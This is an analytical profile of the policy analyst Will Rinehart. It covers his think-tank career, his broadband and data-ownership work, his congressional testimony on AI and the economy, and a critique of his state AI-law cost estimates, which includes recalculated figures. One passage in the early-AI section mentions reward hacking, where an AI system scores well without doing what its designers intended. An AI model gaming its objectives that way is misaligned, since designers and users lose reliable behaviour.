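# Will Rinehart: his career in technology policy and his views on AI regulation

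## Education and posts held

Will Rinehart is an American technology policy analyst and a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI) in Washington. AEI is a think tank, an institute that researches public policy and tries to influence it, usually with donors' money. Rinehart has spent nearly all of his career at think tanks. He started with state budgets and energy, moved on to telecommunications and data, and has recently spent much of his time on artificial intelligence.

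Readers of AI policy tend to come across Rinehart in the American debate over preemption, which is about whether Congress should pass a federal law that overrides the states' own AI rules. An attempt to restrict the states failed in the Senate in July 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). That December, President Trump issued an executive order in favor of a single national policy. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, expects that preemption will require a bipartisan deal even with the White House pushing for it. Rinehart wants a narrow version of preemption, and he bases part of his case on his own estimates of what state AI laws would cost businesses.

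Rinehart also runs AI Policy Hub, a reference website he describes in *Introducing My New AI Tracking Site* (2026). It holds more than 200 executive orders, memoranda and policy documents from the Trump and Biden administrations and tracks AI bills in Congress and the states. Every Monday a script searches LegiScan, a database of legislation, for state bills containing terms such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "facial recognition" and "deepfake". The search picks up bills that mention an algorithm in passing as well as bills that regulate AI developers, so the raw count probably overstates how much AI regulation the states are attempting. Rinehart planned to analyze the bills himself before running them through Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

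He was partly answering the complaint that government is doing nothing about AI. Senator Bernie Sanders had called the technology "completely unregulated", which Rinehart thinks is wrong. A week earlier, in the Washington Post op-ed *A violent reaction to AI is bubbling* (2026), he had written about a Molotov cocktail thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and shots fired at the home of an Indianapolis council member who had backed a data center. He compared these attacks with those of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. In his view, the Luddites turned to sabotage because the law effectively kept them from bargaining over wages, whereas Americans today can go to legislatures, courts, agencies and the ballot box. The 200 documents show that the federal government has been active on AI. They are weaker evidence of how many binding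 duties AI companies face, since an executive order or a memorandum often instructs only the government's own agencies.

### Education and early posts

Rinehart has a bachelor's degree in political science from the University of Illinois and a master's in applied economics from Johns Hopkins University. His published biographies list no graduation years. The fullest, the International Center for Law & Economics' *William Rinehart*, includes an undated job as a research assistant in technology and civic engagement at the University of Illinois Chicago's Institute for Policy and Civic Engagement.

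Rinehart's earliest dated post was in 2008, as a research associate at the Illinois Policy Institute, a free-market think tank, where he studied the state's budget, energy and tax questions. In 2009 he became a Koch Summer Fellow at the Progress & Freedom Foundation, a digital policy think tank, where he worked on advertising policy and internet governance. He has worked on technology ever since. Both years come from the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *William Rinehart*.

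Before his first long post, Rinehart was director of operations at the International Center for Law & Economics, which applies economics to questions of law and regulation, and then a research fellow at TechFreedom, the technology policy group where Jung now works. Neither job has a published start or end date.

### The American Action Forum

Rinehart went from TechFreedom to the American Action Forum (AAF), where he became director of technology and innovation policy. AAF, a nonprofit think tank in Washington, states its aim as "a smaller, smarter government" in an advertisement for his old job, *Director of Technology & Innovation Policy*. That aim places it on the center-right of American economic policy.

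According to the American Action Forum's profile *Will Rinehart*, he covered telecommunications, internet and data policy, with an emphasis on emerging technologies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcast and broadband services, cited him in its regulatory orders, according to the same profile.

It is uncertain when Rinehart joined AAF. Its website stores his portrait in an upload folder from January 2014, which suggests but doesn't prove that he started around then. The evidence for later years is firmer. *Will Rinehart*, a speaker page from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, lists him as AAF's director at two events in the autumn of 2018, one on antitrust and one on European privacy law. He still had the title on December 18, 2019, when he discussed large technology companies, rural broadband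 and AI on the podcast Political Economy with Jim Pethokoukis. He therefore probably spent at least five years at AAF, longer than any dated period elsewhere in his career.

He held most of his outside roles in this period. By 2018 he was serving on two FCC advisory committees, the Broadband Deployment Advisory Committee and one on consumer issues, which his biographies call the Consumer Advocacy Committee. Outsiders on such committees make recommendations, which the commission can reject. That year he was also a fellow of the Internet Law & Policy Foundry, and in 2019 he was a Frédéric Bastiat Fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research center at George Mason University. During his time at AEI, he has remained an expert in the Emerging Technology Working Group of the Federalist Society, the conservative and libertarian lawyers' organization. The group is part of the society's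 Regulatory Transparency Project.

### The Center for Growth and Opportunity

The Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO), a research center at Utah State University, then hired Rinehart as a senior research fellow to manage all its technology policy research from a new Washington office. CGO's executive director, Christopher Koopman, said in the announcement that having Rinehart in Washington would give the Utah center a constant presence in the policy debate there. Rinehart called CGO "still a young organization". His work still centered on telecommunications, internet and data policy, much as it had at AAF.

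The announcement is undated. Based on the podcast, he moved after mid-December 2019, and he had left for AEI by July 2024. His stay may have been much shorter than these dates allow.

Neither AAF's profile of Rinehart nor CGO's announcement names the institution's donors, and the announcement does not describe CGO's politics. Donors matter because technology companies have a direct interest in the rules that Rinehart studied at both places. His biographies do not show whether any of these companies helped pay for the work. CGO does attach a disclaimer to its scholars' statements to the press, saying that the views are their own and not necessarily those of the center or the university.

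### The American Enterprise Institute

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) describes itself as nonpartisan and takes no institutional positions, so Rinehart's arguments there are his alone. It is a 501(c)(3) organization, the American tax category for charities, which means that donors can deduct their gifts and AEI may not campaign for candidates. AEI can still have a political outlook, and its Center for Technology, Science, and Energy, which publishes much of his AI writing, says that it draws on a "center-right tradition" and wants to avoid both populism and "doomerism", the expectation that technology will end in catastrophe.

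Rinehart's field at AEI is the political economy of technology and innovation, roughly the study of how politics and economic interests shape the rules for new technology. PYMNTS's *Written By Will Rinehart* divides this into the regulation of diagnostic tests, agency guidance (documents in which federal agencies explain how they read the law), the CHIPS and Science Act (the 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor manufacturing), and the regulation of AI. He also writes a newsletter, Exformation.

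His exact starting date at AEI, like his other starting dates, is hard to establish. The most recent dated confirmation that he works there is the witness list for *AI and the American Dream*, a Senate Banking Committee hearing on June 11, 2026. He testified alongside a lawyer for a technology trade association, a fellow of the Hudson Institute and the co-executive director of AI Now, a research group critical of the large AI companies.

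### Testimony on AI and the economy

That was at least his second appearance before Congress on AI in seven months. On November 18, 2025, he had given the Joint Economic Committee, a panel of senators and representatives, a long review of the economic research, *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization* (2025). It starts from the idea that AI may be a general-purpose technology, one that can change work across the economy as steam power and electricity did. Such technologies usually spread slowly. American factories began to switch to electricity in the 1890s, but electricity overtook steam only around 1920, and the switch took another twenty years to finish. Owners had laid out their plants around one big engine that drove the machines through belts, and the large gains came once they rebuilt the plants around electric power.

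Rinehart expects similar delays with AI, and the Census Bureau business surveys he cites fit that expectation. The share of American firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 9.9% in September 2025. It was about 30% in the information sector and 3% in construction. How far the comparison with electricity holds depends on whether firms can add AI to the way they already work or must reorganize first, a question he puts to Congress and leaves open. If they can simply add it, the delay could be much shorter than forty years.

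The boldest claim in the November testimony is that generative AI is a "skill equalizer" that helps weaker workers most. The best evidence is a study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) of 5,179 customer support agents, whose employer gave them an AI assistant in stages. The agents resolved 14% more issues per hour on average. Novices and less skilled agents gained about 34%, and the most experienced gained almost nothing. But the testimony also included results that complicate the claim. In a trial with students preparing for a debating competition, the stronger students gained more from AI. In another trial, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer with AI tools, though they believed the tools had made them 20% faster.

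Seven months later he qualified the claim. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy* (2026), his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Rinehart wrote that AI is "not simply a universal skill equalizer". It narrows the gap between workers on tasks that the model does well, but it can widen the gap on tasks at the edge of the model's abilities, where a worker has to know when to distrust it. For this he relied on Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), who found that on 18 business tasks within the AI's abilities, people who used it finished 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster. On a management problem that the researchers chose because it lay outside those abilities, AI users were 19% less likely to reach a correct answer. Several of the trials in his review tested GPT-4 or coding tools from early 2025, which newer models have since overtaken. The general pattern may well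 still hold, but the tasks those tools failed at are a poor guide to what current ones fail at.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while it grew by 6 to 9% among older workers in those occupations. Rinehart prefers his own theory, that AI has clogged the hiring process, to the obvious explanation that AI has taken over entry-level tasks. Applicants can now send out tailored applications in bulk, and employers can post openings they are in no hurry to fill, so it has become harder for either side to tell who is serious. Experienced people get around the problem with references, portfolios and contacts, but beginners have few of these.

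A flood of machine-written applications could plausibly have reduced entry-level hiring, but the evidence is thin. Rinehart cites an analysis by the economist Jack Meyer, who compared job vacancies with unemployment among recent graduates and concluded that the market had become worse at turning openings into hires. However, Meyer's later group begins with the graduates of 2021, and ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so something other than AI may have started the change. The Brynjolfsson study also found that entry-level employment fell where AI mostly automates the work but not where it mostly assists the worker, while a flood of applications should hurt beginners in both kinds of job. Hiring trouble could still account for part of the decline, and Rinehart claims only that it "could help explain" the pattern. His recommendations to the Senate in June 2026 included better data on AI's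 effects and planning for several possible economic outcomes.

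## Work on broadband, data and large technology companies

Rinehart expects AI to take years to bring benefits, a view similar to his earlier one on rural broadband. At AAF he argued that a fast internet line does little for a local economy until people use it, and that federal policy focused too much on building lines. In the same years he wrote about personal data, the large technology companies and, increasingly, algorithms.

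### Rural broadband

The first Trump administration hoped that faster internet would revive rural economies. Rinehart examined this idea in *A Look At Rural Broadband Economics*, which AAF published on August 14, 2018. He combined Department of Agriculture data on rural counties with 55.6 million records of what internet providers told the FCC they offered in each census block.

The paper is most convincing on who lacked broadband. The FCC's standard was a download speed of 25 megabits per second and an upload speed of 3, and 24 million Americans had no ground-based fixed service that met it. Counting satellite service reduced the figure to 14 million. Lowering the standard to 20 and 2 would have counted about 2.8 million more people as having broadband, with no change in their service. The administration planned to concentrate on "micropolitan" areas, which center on towns of 10,000 to 50,000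 people. Rinehart found that only 6% of people in the cores of these areas lacked broadband, compared with 29% in the commuter districts around them and 38% in the most remote places.

His economic test is weaker. He concluded that rural growth was connected with adoption (households subscribing) but not with access. His regression, though, uses 13 county characteristics, such as income, education and population density, to predict how many people have access or subscribe. Those characteristics explain 4.5% of the variation in access and 16.5% of the variation in adoption, and this is his basis for writing that adoption explains economic trends "four times better". Of the four economic measures he cared about (unemployment, household income, change in employment and change in population), only income has a clear statistical link with adoption, and the reason may be that people with more money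 are more willing to pay for internet service. He also tried the FCC's older standard of 4 and 1, but nearly every county in the data already met it, so he could not have found a connection that way.

Earlier research from Cornell University gave Rinehart better support, linking internet service to growth only where people had adopted it. He wanted the government to help more people get online and to direct any network funding to the places with the greatest need, even if the service fell short of the official speed.

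Christopher Mitchell, a critic of the big cable companies, had challenged Rinehart on speed in the Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Community Broadband Bits Episode 281*, a podcast recorded before the paper came out. Rinehart complained that the 25-megabit standard excluded DSL, internet over telephone lines, because one common version of it topped out at 24.5. Mitchell replied that almost nobody gets the maximum, since DSL slows down over distance and rural lines are long. He said the government was paying AT&T more than $2,000 per household for DSL upgrades and would have to pay again within about five years. Rinehart granted that American lines were longer than European ones and that the problem had no easy solution. Mitchell had the better argument on this point, at least for remote areas.

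Rinehart was also cautious because of the cost. In a blog post, *Rural Broadband Isn't Like Rural Electrification*, Rinehart (2019) disputed politicians' comparison of rural broadband with the electrification of farms in the 1930s. He pointed out that the New Deal agency could rely on loans because it had cut the cost of building power lines by more than a third within a few years, whereas the cost of broadband had not fallen in this way. Fiber cost $20,000 to $60,000 per mile, and one project in rural Wisconsin expected to spend about $8,000 per household, compared with roughly $900 for Verizon's network in city centers.

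Economists usually answer that the benefits are spread too widely for a private company to collect. Truth on the Market's *The Last Mile Is a Paper Trail* (2026) lists better education, higher property values and better health care among these benefits. Few of them would show up in one year's county employment figures, so even a sound regression of Rinehart's kind could miss much of the value.

In 2021 Congress went ahead on a far larger scale, appropriating $65 billion for broadband, including $42.45 billion for a single program, BEAD, according to Brookings' *Maximizing New Federal Investments in Broadband for Rural America* (2023). According to a critical opinion piece in DC Journal (2025), the program had not connected a single home by the middle of 2025. That is evidence against how the program was run, but little evidence about whether the connections would be worth having. The Fiber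 Broadband Association, an industry body, reports more start-ups in rural communities with higher broadband adoption. This fits Rinehart's emphasis on use, though there is the same doubt about which causes which, and people can adopt broadband only where it is available.

It is hard to tell how much of this work reached regulators. His biographies from the American Action Forum and the Center for Growth and Opportunity mention citations in FCC orders and Supreme Court petitions but identify none of them. An agency may cite an outside comment to adopt, reject or merely record it.

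### Who should own personal data

In April 2018, as Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress about privacy, AAF released Rinehart's paper on the law and economics of "owning your data". He opposed giving people a property right in their personal data that would let them sell or withhold it. He made his fullest case to the Senate Banking Committee on October 24, 2019, in *Hearing on Data Ownership* (2019).

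He first argued that copyright and patents exist because information is easy to copy, so people would produce too little of it if they couldn't charge for it. Privacy law, by contrast, aims to limit how far information spreads. He then asked who would own the data. Users volunteer some of it, such as an age or a photograph, but the platform observes what people do with it and infers more from the pattern, so the valuable part is a joint product. Germany had this problem with connected cars, because the manufacturer, the driver and the passenger all had a plausible claim. Finally, he pointed out that American law already protected credit records and children's data without making anyone their owner.

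An appendix adds a standard economic model of ownership. A platform invests an amount *e* in analyzing data and creates value *V(e)*. If it keeps all the gains, it invests until the last dollar brings in one dollar, or *V′(e)* = 1. If it must bargain with the user and give up half, it stops when the last dollar brings in two, or *V′(e)* = 2, so it invests too little. The same holds for the user's investment. Rinehart assumed that users' behavior hardly changes with ownership while platforms' investment does, and concluded that the platform should have control.

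The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but the model has only one buyer and one seller, and no separate term for the harm a user suffers if a company leaks or misuses the data. Jones and a colleague start from the fact that many firms can use the same data at once. A firm that fears new competitors may hoard its data. Consumers who held the rights would weigh their own privacy and sell to many firms, and the outcome could be close to the best possible. This is the strongest economic reply to Rinehart, but it leaves his practical question open, because someone would still have to decide which data belongs to whom.

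Rinehart also doubted that the payments would amount to much. The technologist Jaron Lanier had estimated that a household of four could earn about $20,000 for its data, presumably per year. In *How Do You Value Data?*, another of his 2019 blog posts, Rinehart called this high "by any measure" and went through four ways of valuing data. Facebook's revenue was about $112 per North American user. Market prices were lower still. In his testimony he gave $0.0005 for a person's age, gender and location, and noted that most people's data sold for less than a dollar in total. But one of his own measures contradicts him, because valuing the time people spend on Facebook at the average wage gave about $6,700 per user per year, more than Lanier's $5,000 per person. This is probably because the method measures what Facebook is worth to its users rather than what their data is worth to Facebook.

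The last part of the testimony covers compliance costs, the staff time and fees that a business spends to meet a legal rule. In one survey, 40% of companies had spent more than $10 million preparing for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. California's official assessment of its 2018 privacy act put the total cost at $55 billion, with between 15,643 and 570,066 businesses affected. Rinehart later used similar figures in the debate over state AI laws. Such totals leave out what people gain from privacy, and the 36-fold range in the number of businesses makes California's total less reliable. His example from Chile is better evidence because it includes both the people who gained and those who lost. When Chile stopped credit bureaus from reporting certain defaults in 2012, credit became cheaper for most of the poorer defaulters and more expensive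 for other borrowers, and total lending fell by 3.5%.

Many of his opponents on privacy agreed with him about data ownership. The law review article *Beyond Data Ownership* accepts that property rules alone fail to protect people, but proposes that individuals be able to sue over privacy harms and that the law restrict what companies do with data after collecting it. Jeffrey Ritter, another witness at the hearing, called comprehensive reform long overdue (*Statement of Jeffrey Ritter*, 2019). Rinehart's case against ownership does not apply to these proposals. His only argument against them was their cost, and AAF's summary of his 2018 paper allowed that regulation might be necessary if it addressed specific problems.

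He continued to work on the subject at CGO. On the Acast podcast *The Challenges with Data Ownership*, he discussed the "data dividend" that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had proposed, and the producers referred listeners to the AAF paper. He also covered other subjects there. In August 2021 the Federalist Society published *Why Capitalists in Space Are Good for Americans' Future*, which he wrote with Adam Thierer after several billionaires had launched their own rockets. On a Cato podcast, *The Tech/Innovation Policy Conversation We Need*, he complained that the people who should be getting government out of the way of innovation were distracted.

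### Large technology companies

In a December 2019 interview, Pethokoukis asked Rinehart why so many politicians had turned against Google, Facebook and Amazon, and whether these companies were monopolies. Rinehart had been writing about such questions for two years, and he usually doubted that the problem was as large as critics thought.

The "kill zone" is the idea that the biggest technology companies scare investors away from start-ups that might compete with them. A study commissioned by Facebook found no shortage of venture capital in technology as a whole. The economist Ian Hathaway looked at the three lines of business that Amazon, Google and Facebook dominated, and found that first-time funding had fallen much more there than in comparable industries. In a November 2018 post, collected in *Articles by Will Rinehart*, Rinehart answered "perhaps" and gave reasons for doubt. Hathaway's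 comparison cannot show that the three companies caused the decline, but it is more relevant than the Facebook study, because an average for all technology could hide a decline in those lines of business.

Rinehart took a similar view of broadband providers. He told Mitchell that having three or four in a region usually works well, because a network is expensive and a small company has few customers to share the cost. Mitchell was worried about the national market, where anyone with a new idea for broadband would have to deal with the only two major cable companies, Comcast and Charter.

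Rinehart also wrote about net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, a year after it was repealed. He quoted a Wired writer who found that the internet had not changed drastically but added that it had never been very neutral. Free Press (2024), a group that supports the rules, later looked at what providers tell their investors and concluded that FCC regulation was a "non-factor" in their spending. If both observations are right, the benefits and harms of the rules were probably smaller than supporters and opponents expected.

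### Expertise in Congress

In June 2019 the online journal Cato Unbound published an exchange on whether to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress defunded it in 1995. Kevin Kosar, who had worked at the Congressional Research Service, argued for reviving the office. Rinehart replied in *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019).

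Rinehart argued that Congress had created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to gain power as well as knowledge, because both parties then wanted a counterweight to the president's experts. He saw little such demand in 2019. The office had won the trust of both parties in the 1980s by refusing to endorse legislation, but this left it with no one to defend it when the cuts came, even though it had few enemies. He preferred to expand technology assessment at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and to reduce turnover among congressional staff.

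Kosar disagreed about why the OTA died. In *Making Sure Congress Isn't Outgunned* (2019), he wrote that some Republicans had always seen it as a Democratic project, and that a new office could avoid this with careful leadership. He also thought the GAO was too slow and too much like an accounting firm, and that committee staff tend to leave soon and serve their party while they stay. Some evidence supported Rinehart, since a 1991 project by AEI and the Brookings Institution had found the OTA highly credible with members of both parties.

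In his closing essay, *Congress Shifted Advocacy. Can It Shift Back?* (2019), Rinehart questioned whether more expertise would change much. He argued that some of the senators whom reporters had mocked for their questioning of Zuckerberg had asked good questions, such as what a dissatisfied user could switch to. In his view, congressional offices had moved their effort from policy analysis to communication, and a new agency would not reverse that. He called his points "arguments for ambivalence" and expected a revived Office of Technology Assessment to make a marginal difference at best. Kosar did not expect a revolution either. But even a marginal improvement could well be worth the cost. Another contributor, Berin Szóka, put the cost of restarting the office at $6 million, when the FCC alone had a budget of $450 million.

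### Early views on AI

Rinehart's main early statement on AI is his essay in *Approaches to Regulating Technology* (2019), a volume he edited for AAF with contributions from Ryan Hagemann and others. He opposed a single regulatory framework for AI. He argued that because AI is a general-purpose technology, some industries might need new liability rules and others more consumer safeguards. He thought early legislation would drive away investors, and cited European privacy law as a cautionary example.

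In the meantime he favored "soft law", meaning guidance, voluntary standards and agreements that no one can directly enforce. Hagemann's example was the Department of Transportation's guidelines for self-driving cars, which government could revise faster than a statute. Hagemann also reported the progressive objection that soft law fails to prevent the excesses of self-regulation. That objection matters most for decisions about individuals, since people cannot enforce a voluntary standard when an algorithm wrongly refuses them a loan.

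Rinehart had considered such decisions in a 2018 review of Cathy O'Neil's *Weapons of Math Destruction*, a book about the damage that secret scoring models do in lending, hiring and sentencing. He thought O'Neil gave algorithms too much agency and neglected the politics behind their use. A study of Kentucky, which he cited in the AAF essay, partly supports his view. After the state introduced an algorithm to guide bail decisions, judges changed their practice at first but later returned to their old habits. Institutions clearly shape what an algorithm does, but scoring models can still do harm where institutions follow them.

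He also urged policymakers to "temper concerns" about AI ethics. He wrote that researchers faced not the Terminator but practical obstacles such as reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. He offered this as reassurance, although reward hacking is itself a failure to make AI behave as intended. In July 2019 he added a list of AI disappointments, including IBM's closure of its Watson tool for drug discovery and a prediction that driverless cars would take 30 to 50 years to spread. AI has advanced enormously since, and the list is now a poor guide to what it can do. Alongside the list, he argued that companies must reorganize their management before they can benefit from new technology. That point has held up better, and it became the center of his testimony in 2025.

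The 2019 volume also contains an early version of his position on preemption. In his introduction to Jennifer Huddleston's essay on privacy, Rinehart wrote that 50 different state laws would cause problems and that a federal law was the only real solution. He was asking for one national rule on privacy while opposing a single framework for AI. These positions are compatible because Congress can override the states and still treat a medical device differently from a hiring tool, but it would then have to write the rules for each.

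## What AI laws would cost, and who should make them

By 2025, states were writing their own AI rules, and Rinehart tried to estimate their cost. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published on March 19, Rinehart (2025) compared official estimates of the work required by two sets of draft rules with estimates from three AI models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. He concluded that officials were probably underestimating the burden and that the California rules alone could cost tens of billions of dollars. He may be right about the burden of some of the rules, but his cost figure comes from an arithmetic error that makes his totals about ten times too large.

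### The two sets of draft rules

California's privacy regulator proposed the first set in November 2024. A business would have to write a risk assessment before processing personal data in ways that put privacy at significant risk, such as selling it. The draft also covered automated decision-making technology (ADMT), software used to make significant decisions about people, such as those on credit, housing or jobs. Businesses would have to tell people about the software in advance and let them opt out.

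These rules carry out a privacy law that California's voters approved in 2020, though Rinehart traced them to three bills that Governor Newsom signed in September 2024. He treated the rules' cost as a lower bound for AI regulation elsewhere, since Colorado's AI law and a Connecticut proposal had similar provisions.

The second set came from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security in September 2024. According to the text on GovInfo, it was aimed at AI models that could pose a serious risk to security or public health. Companies with such models, or with very large computing clusters, would report to the bureau every quarter. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year in total, for at most 15 companies. Rinehart divided the 5,000 hours by 15 and got 333 hours per company. That is the lowest average the estimate allows, because fewer companies would mean more hours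 each (1,000 if there were five). Three trade groups told the bureau that 5,000 hours was far too low.

### Official hours and model hours

Rinehart asked each model to play a compliance officer at an affected company and estimate the hours needed in the first year and in each later year.

| Hours per company | Official | Claude and Grok | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, first year | 120 | 400–580 | 90–250 |
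| Risk assessment, each later year | 18–36 | 150–240 | 40–150 |
| ADMT, first year | 240–360 | 450–730 | 80–300 |
| Commerce reporting, first year | 333 | 1,140 (Claude), 380 (Grok) | 280 |

Rinehart wrote that the models "consistently predicted much higher compliance costs" than the official sources. For the first year, this is true of Claude's estimates and mostly true of Grok's. ChatGPT's range for risk assessments includes the official figure, and most of its other first-year estimates are below the official ones. For later years, all three models' estimates are well above California's. Six months after his first description, Rinehart instead wrote that the March results had usually been close to the official first-year figures and had differed mainly on ongoing costs.

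### The arithmetic

The official figures come from Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, the economic study that California commissioned. After talking to people in industry, they estimated that a risk assessment would take 120 hours. They averaged the hourly wages of office staff ($25.91), compliance officers ($42.67) and lawyers ($100.61) to get $56.40, so each business would spend $6,768 in the first year. If all 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law had to do one, the total would be $354 million. The economists did not know how many would, so they averaged the costs for 25%, 50% and 100% of businesses to get $207 million. They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30% of that, or $31 to $62 million.

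At $62 million a year, the nine later years add $558 million, so the ten-year total is less than $0.8 billion. Rinehart then converted the costs to present value, which is what future costs are worth today, using a discount rate of 2% a year. His figure is $4 billion to $7 billion, even though discounting can only reduce the total.

Rinehart's estimate for ADMT, $18 billion to $28 billion, was also higher than the official one. The official estimate was $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, or at most $3.1 billion over ten years.

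The next table sets his published totals beside the present values that the same inputs give at his 2% rate.

| Ten-year cost, in billions of dollars | Published | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment, official average | 4.4–7.0 | 0.45–0.70 |
| ADMT, official average | 18–28 | 1.8–2.8 |
| Risk assessment, all businesses | 7.6–12.0 | 0.8–1.2 |
| ADMT, all businesses | 31–49 | 3.1–4.8 |
| Risk assessment, all businesses, Claude and Grok hours | 47.3–74.1 | 4.7–7.3 |

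A misplaced decimal point would explain the pattern. AEI's copy of the article still had the original figures in July 2026, with no correction. Other estimates also rule out the published totals. In critical comments on the draft, the state's chamber of commerce cited the official cost of the entire package, $1.08 billion a year (CalChamber, 2024). That figure includes expensive cybersecurity audits, which Rinehart left out of his totals. Over ten years it comes to about $11 billion, well below his lowest figure for ADMT alone.

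Rinehart's preferred estimate assumed that every covered business would have to comply, and it used official wages. The corrected estimate is about $4 billion to $6 billion for the two California provisions together, instead of $39 billion to $61 billion. This is still a lot of money, but it is spread over ten years and more than 50,000 businesses.

The error inflates all the totals by about the same factor, so the ratios between them are largely unchanged. Rinehart wrote that risk assessments would cost ten times the official estimate if they took as many hours as Claude and Grok estimated. That comparison is misleading, however, because the model totals assume that all 52,326 businesses must comply, while the official average assumes that about 58% must. With the same number of businesses, the models' cost is about six times the official one.

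### How far to trust the models

Even a sixfold gap would matter if the models were right, but the two sets of hours may not measure the same thing. Behnke and colleagues counted only the work the new rule would add to existing legal requirements. They wrote that a complete risk assessment typically takes months and involves several employees, and that including all of it would make the cost "significantly higher". A model asked how long compliance takes could easily have counted the whole assessment.

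The estimates for later years are open to a similar doubt. The draft required a business to review its risk assessment every three years, or sooner if it made a material change to how it used the data. The official economists simplified this to a light review every year. Claude and Grok's estimates of 150 to 240 hours a year would make sense for a company that changes its data practices often, but seem high for one that doesn't.

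Rinehart had good reasons to distrust the official numbers too. The economists got the 240 to 360 hours for ADMT by assuming four to six hours of work a day for 60 working days, based on their own understanding of the rules. They also made no allowance for companies that need several risk assessments, and they assumed that businesses would do the work in-house. Rinehart fairly pointed out that many small firms would have to hire consultants, and that at $148 an hour the 120 hours would cost $17,760. But his market rate for programmers, $395 an hour, is much harder to believe as an average, since it amounts to more than $800,000 for a full working year.

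He also cited a 2018 Government Accountability Office review of 200 federal paperwork estimates. The auditors found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. This shows that official estimates can be badly wrong, but it gives no reason to think they are usually too low.

The main weakness of his method is that he had no measured costs to compare the answers with. He took the idea from Park and colleagues (2024), who built AI simulations of 1,052 real people from interviews and checked how well the simulations reproduced those people's attitudes and behavior. Rinehart's simulated compliance officers were not based on real people, so he could not check their answers this way. The three models may have given high numbers because they were trained on the same complaints about regulation. He did link the full conversations and data in the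 version he posted on the forum LessWrong, *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, so others can rerun the exercise.

He acknowledged much of this. He called all the estimates "heroic", described the models as a "gut check" on official figures, and wrote that the costs might be justified.

But Rinehart's article mentioned none of the financial benefits projected in the same official study. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) estimated that businesses would gain an average of almost $19 billion a year over ten years from reduced cybercrime, far more than the costs.

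The official benefit estimates, however, deserve at least as much suspicion as his cost estimates. In its final *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement*, the agency expected the package to save California $111 billion in 2037 alone. Behnke and colleagues report that losses in complaints to the FBI's national cybercrime center totaled $37.4 billion from 2019 to 2023. Many crimes go unreported and losses are growing, but it is hard to see how privacy paperwork and security audits in one state could save about three times that sum in a single year. The agency also attributed none of these savings to the ADMT rules. The official study puts no dollar value on their benefits, such as less discrimination and more control over personal data.

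### What became of the rules

The Commerce proposal was part of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025, according to CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*. Rinehart's article appeared after the revocation but did not mention it. It is unclear whether the department ever formally withdrew the proposal.

California went ahead, but with much narrower rules. The agency's board adopted them 5–0 on July 24, 2025, according to the law firm DWT's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). The state's Office of Administrative Law approved them that September, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Wyrick Robbins' *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply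 with the automated decision-making rules and until December 31, 2027 to complete risk assessments for data processing already under way. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Risk Assessments Under the CCPA* (2026) gives April 1, 2028 as the deadline for sending the state a summary of those assessments.

The biggest change was to the ADMT rules, which in their final form apply only when software makes a significant decision without real human involvement. The California Privacy Protection Agency also dropped insurance and criminal justice from the list of significant decisions, and it removed advertising, extensive profiling and the training of AI systems from the ADMT rules. In its *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*, the agency estimated that 5,233 businesses would have to comply, a tenth of those covered by the privacy law. Rinehart's preferred estimate had assumed that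 all of them would. The 10% figure is a judgment by the agency's staff, but a rule about one use of software was unlikely to affect every business.

The revised ten-year costs are $621 million for risk assessments and $448 million for automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The ADMT cost is about $86,000 per affected business. The cost of the whole package fell from $9.7 billion to $4.8 billion, and 71% of the lower figure is for cybersecurity audits.

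Businesses will soon have records of the hours they actually spend on compliance, which could show whether 120 or 500 is closer to the truth. The hours required may also change over time. Both the official study and Rinehart priced the work as human labor, but much of it is organizing information and keeping records, which AI can increasingly do. A legislature worried about cost could delay a requirement until software can do most of the work.

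### His case against state bills

Rinehart used the method again on two state bills. In June 2025 he wrote in City Journal about New York's RAISE Act, which would regulate companies that develop the most advanced AI models. The AI models he used estimated that the bill would require 1,070 to 2,810 hours of work in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. He described the first-year burden as effectively one full-time employee and took the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford one more employee, so cost is a weak argument against the bill if these estimates are right.

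His case against California's AB 1018 is stronger. The bill would have required impact assessments, disclosures, appeals and, from 2030, outside audits for automated systems used in consequential decisions. In *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill*, Rinehart (2025) objected that its definitions would cover almost any computation a business uses. The State Water Board had warned that even Excel workbooks might count. He also saw little sense in regulating a restaurant's scheduling software much as one would a system that screens loan applicants. He had already argued in 2019 that different uses of AI need different rules.

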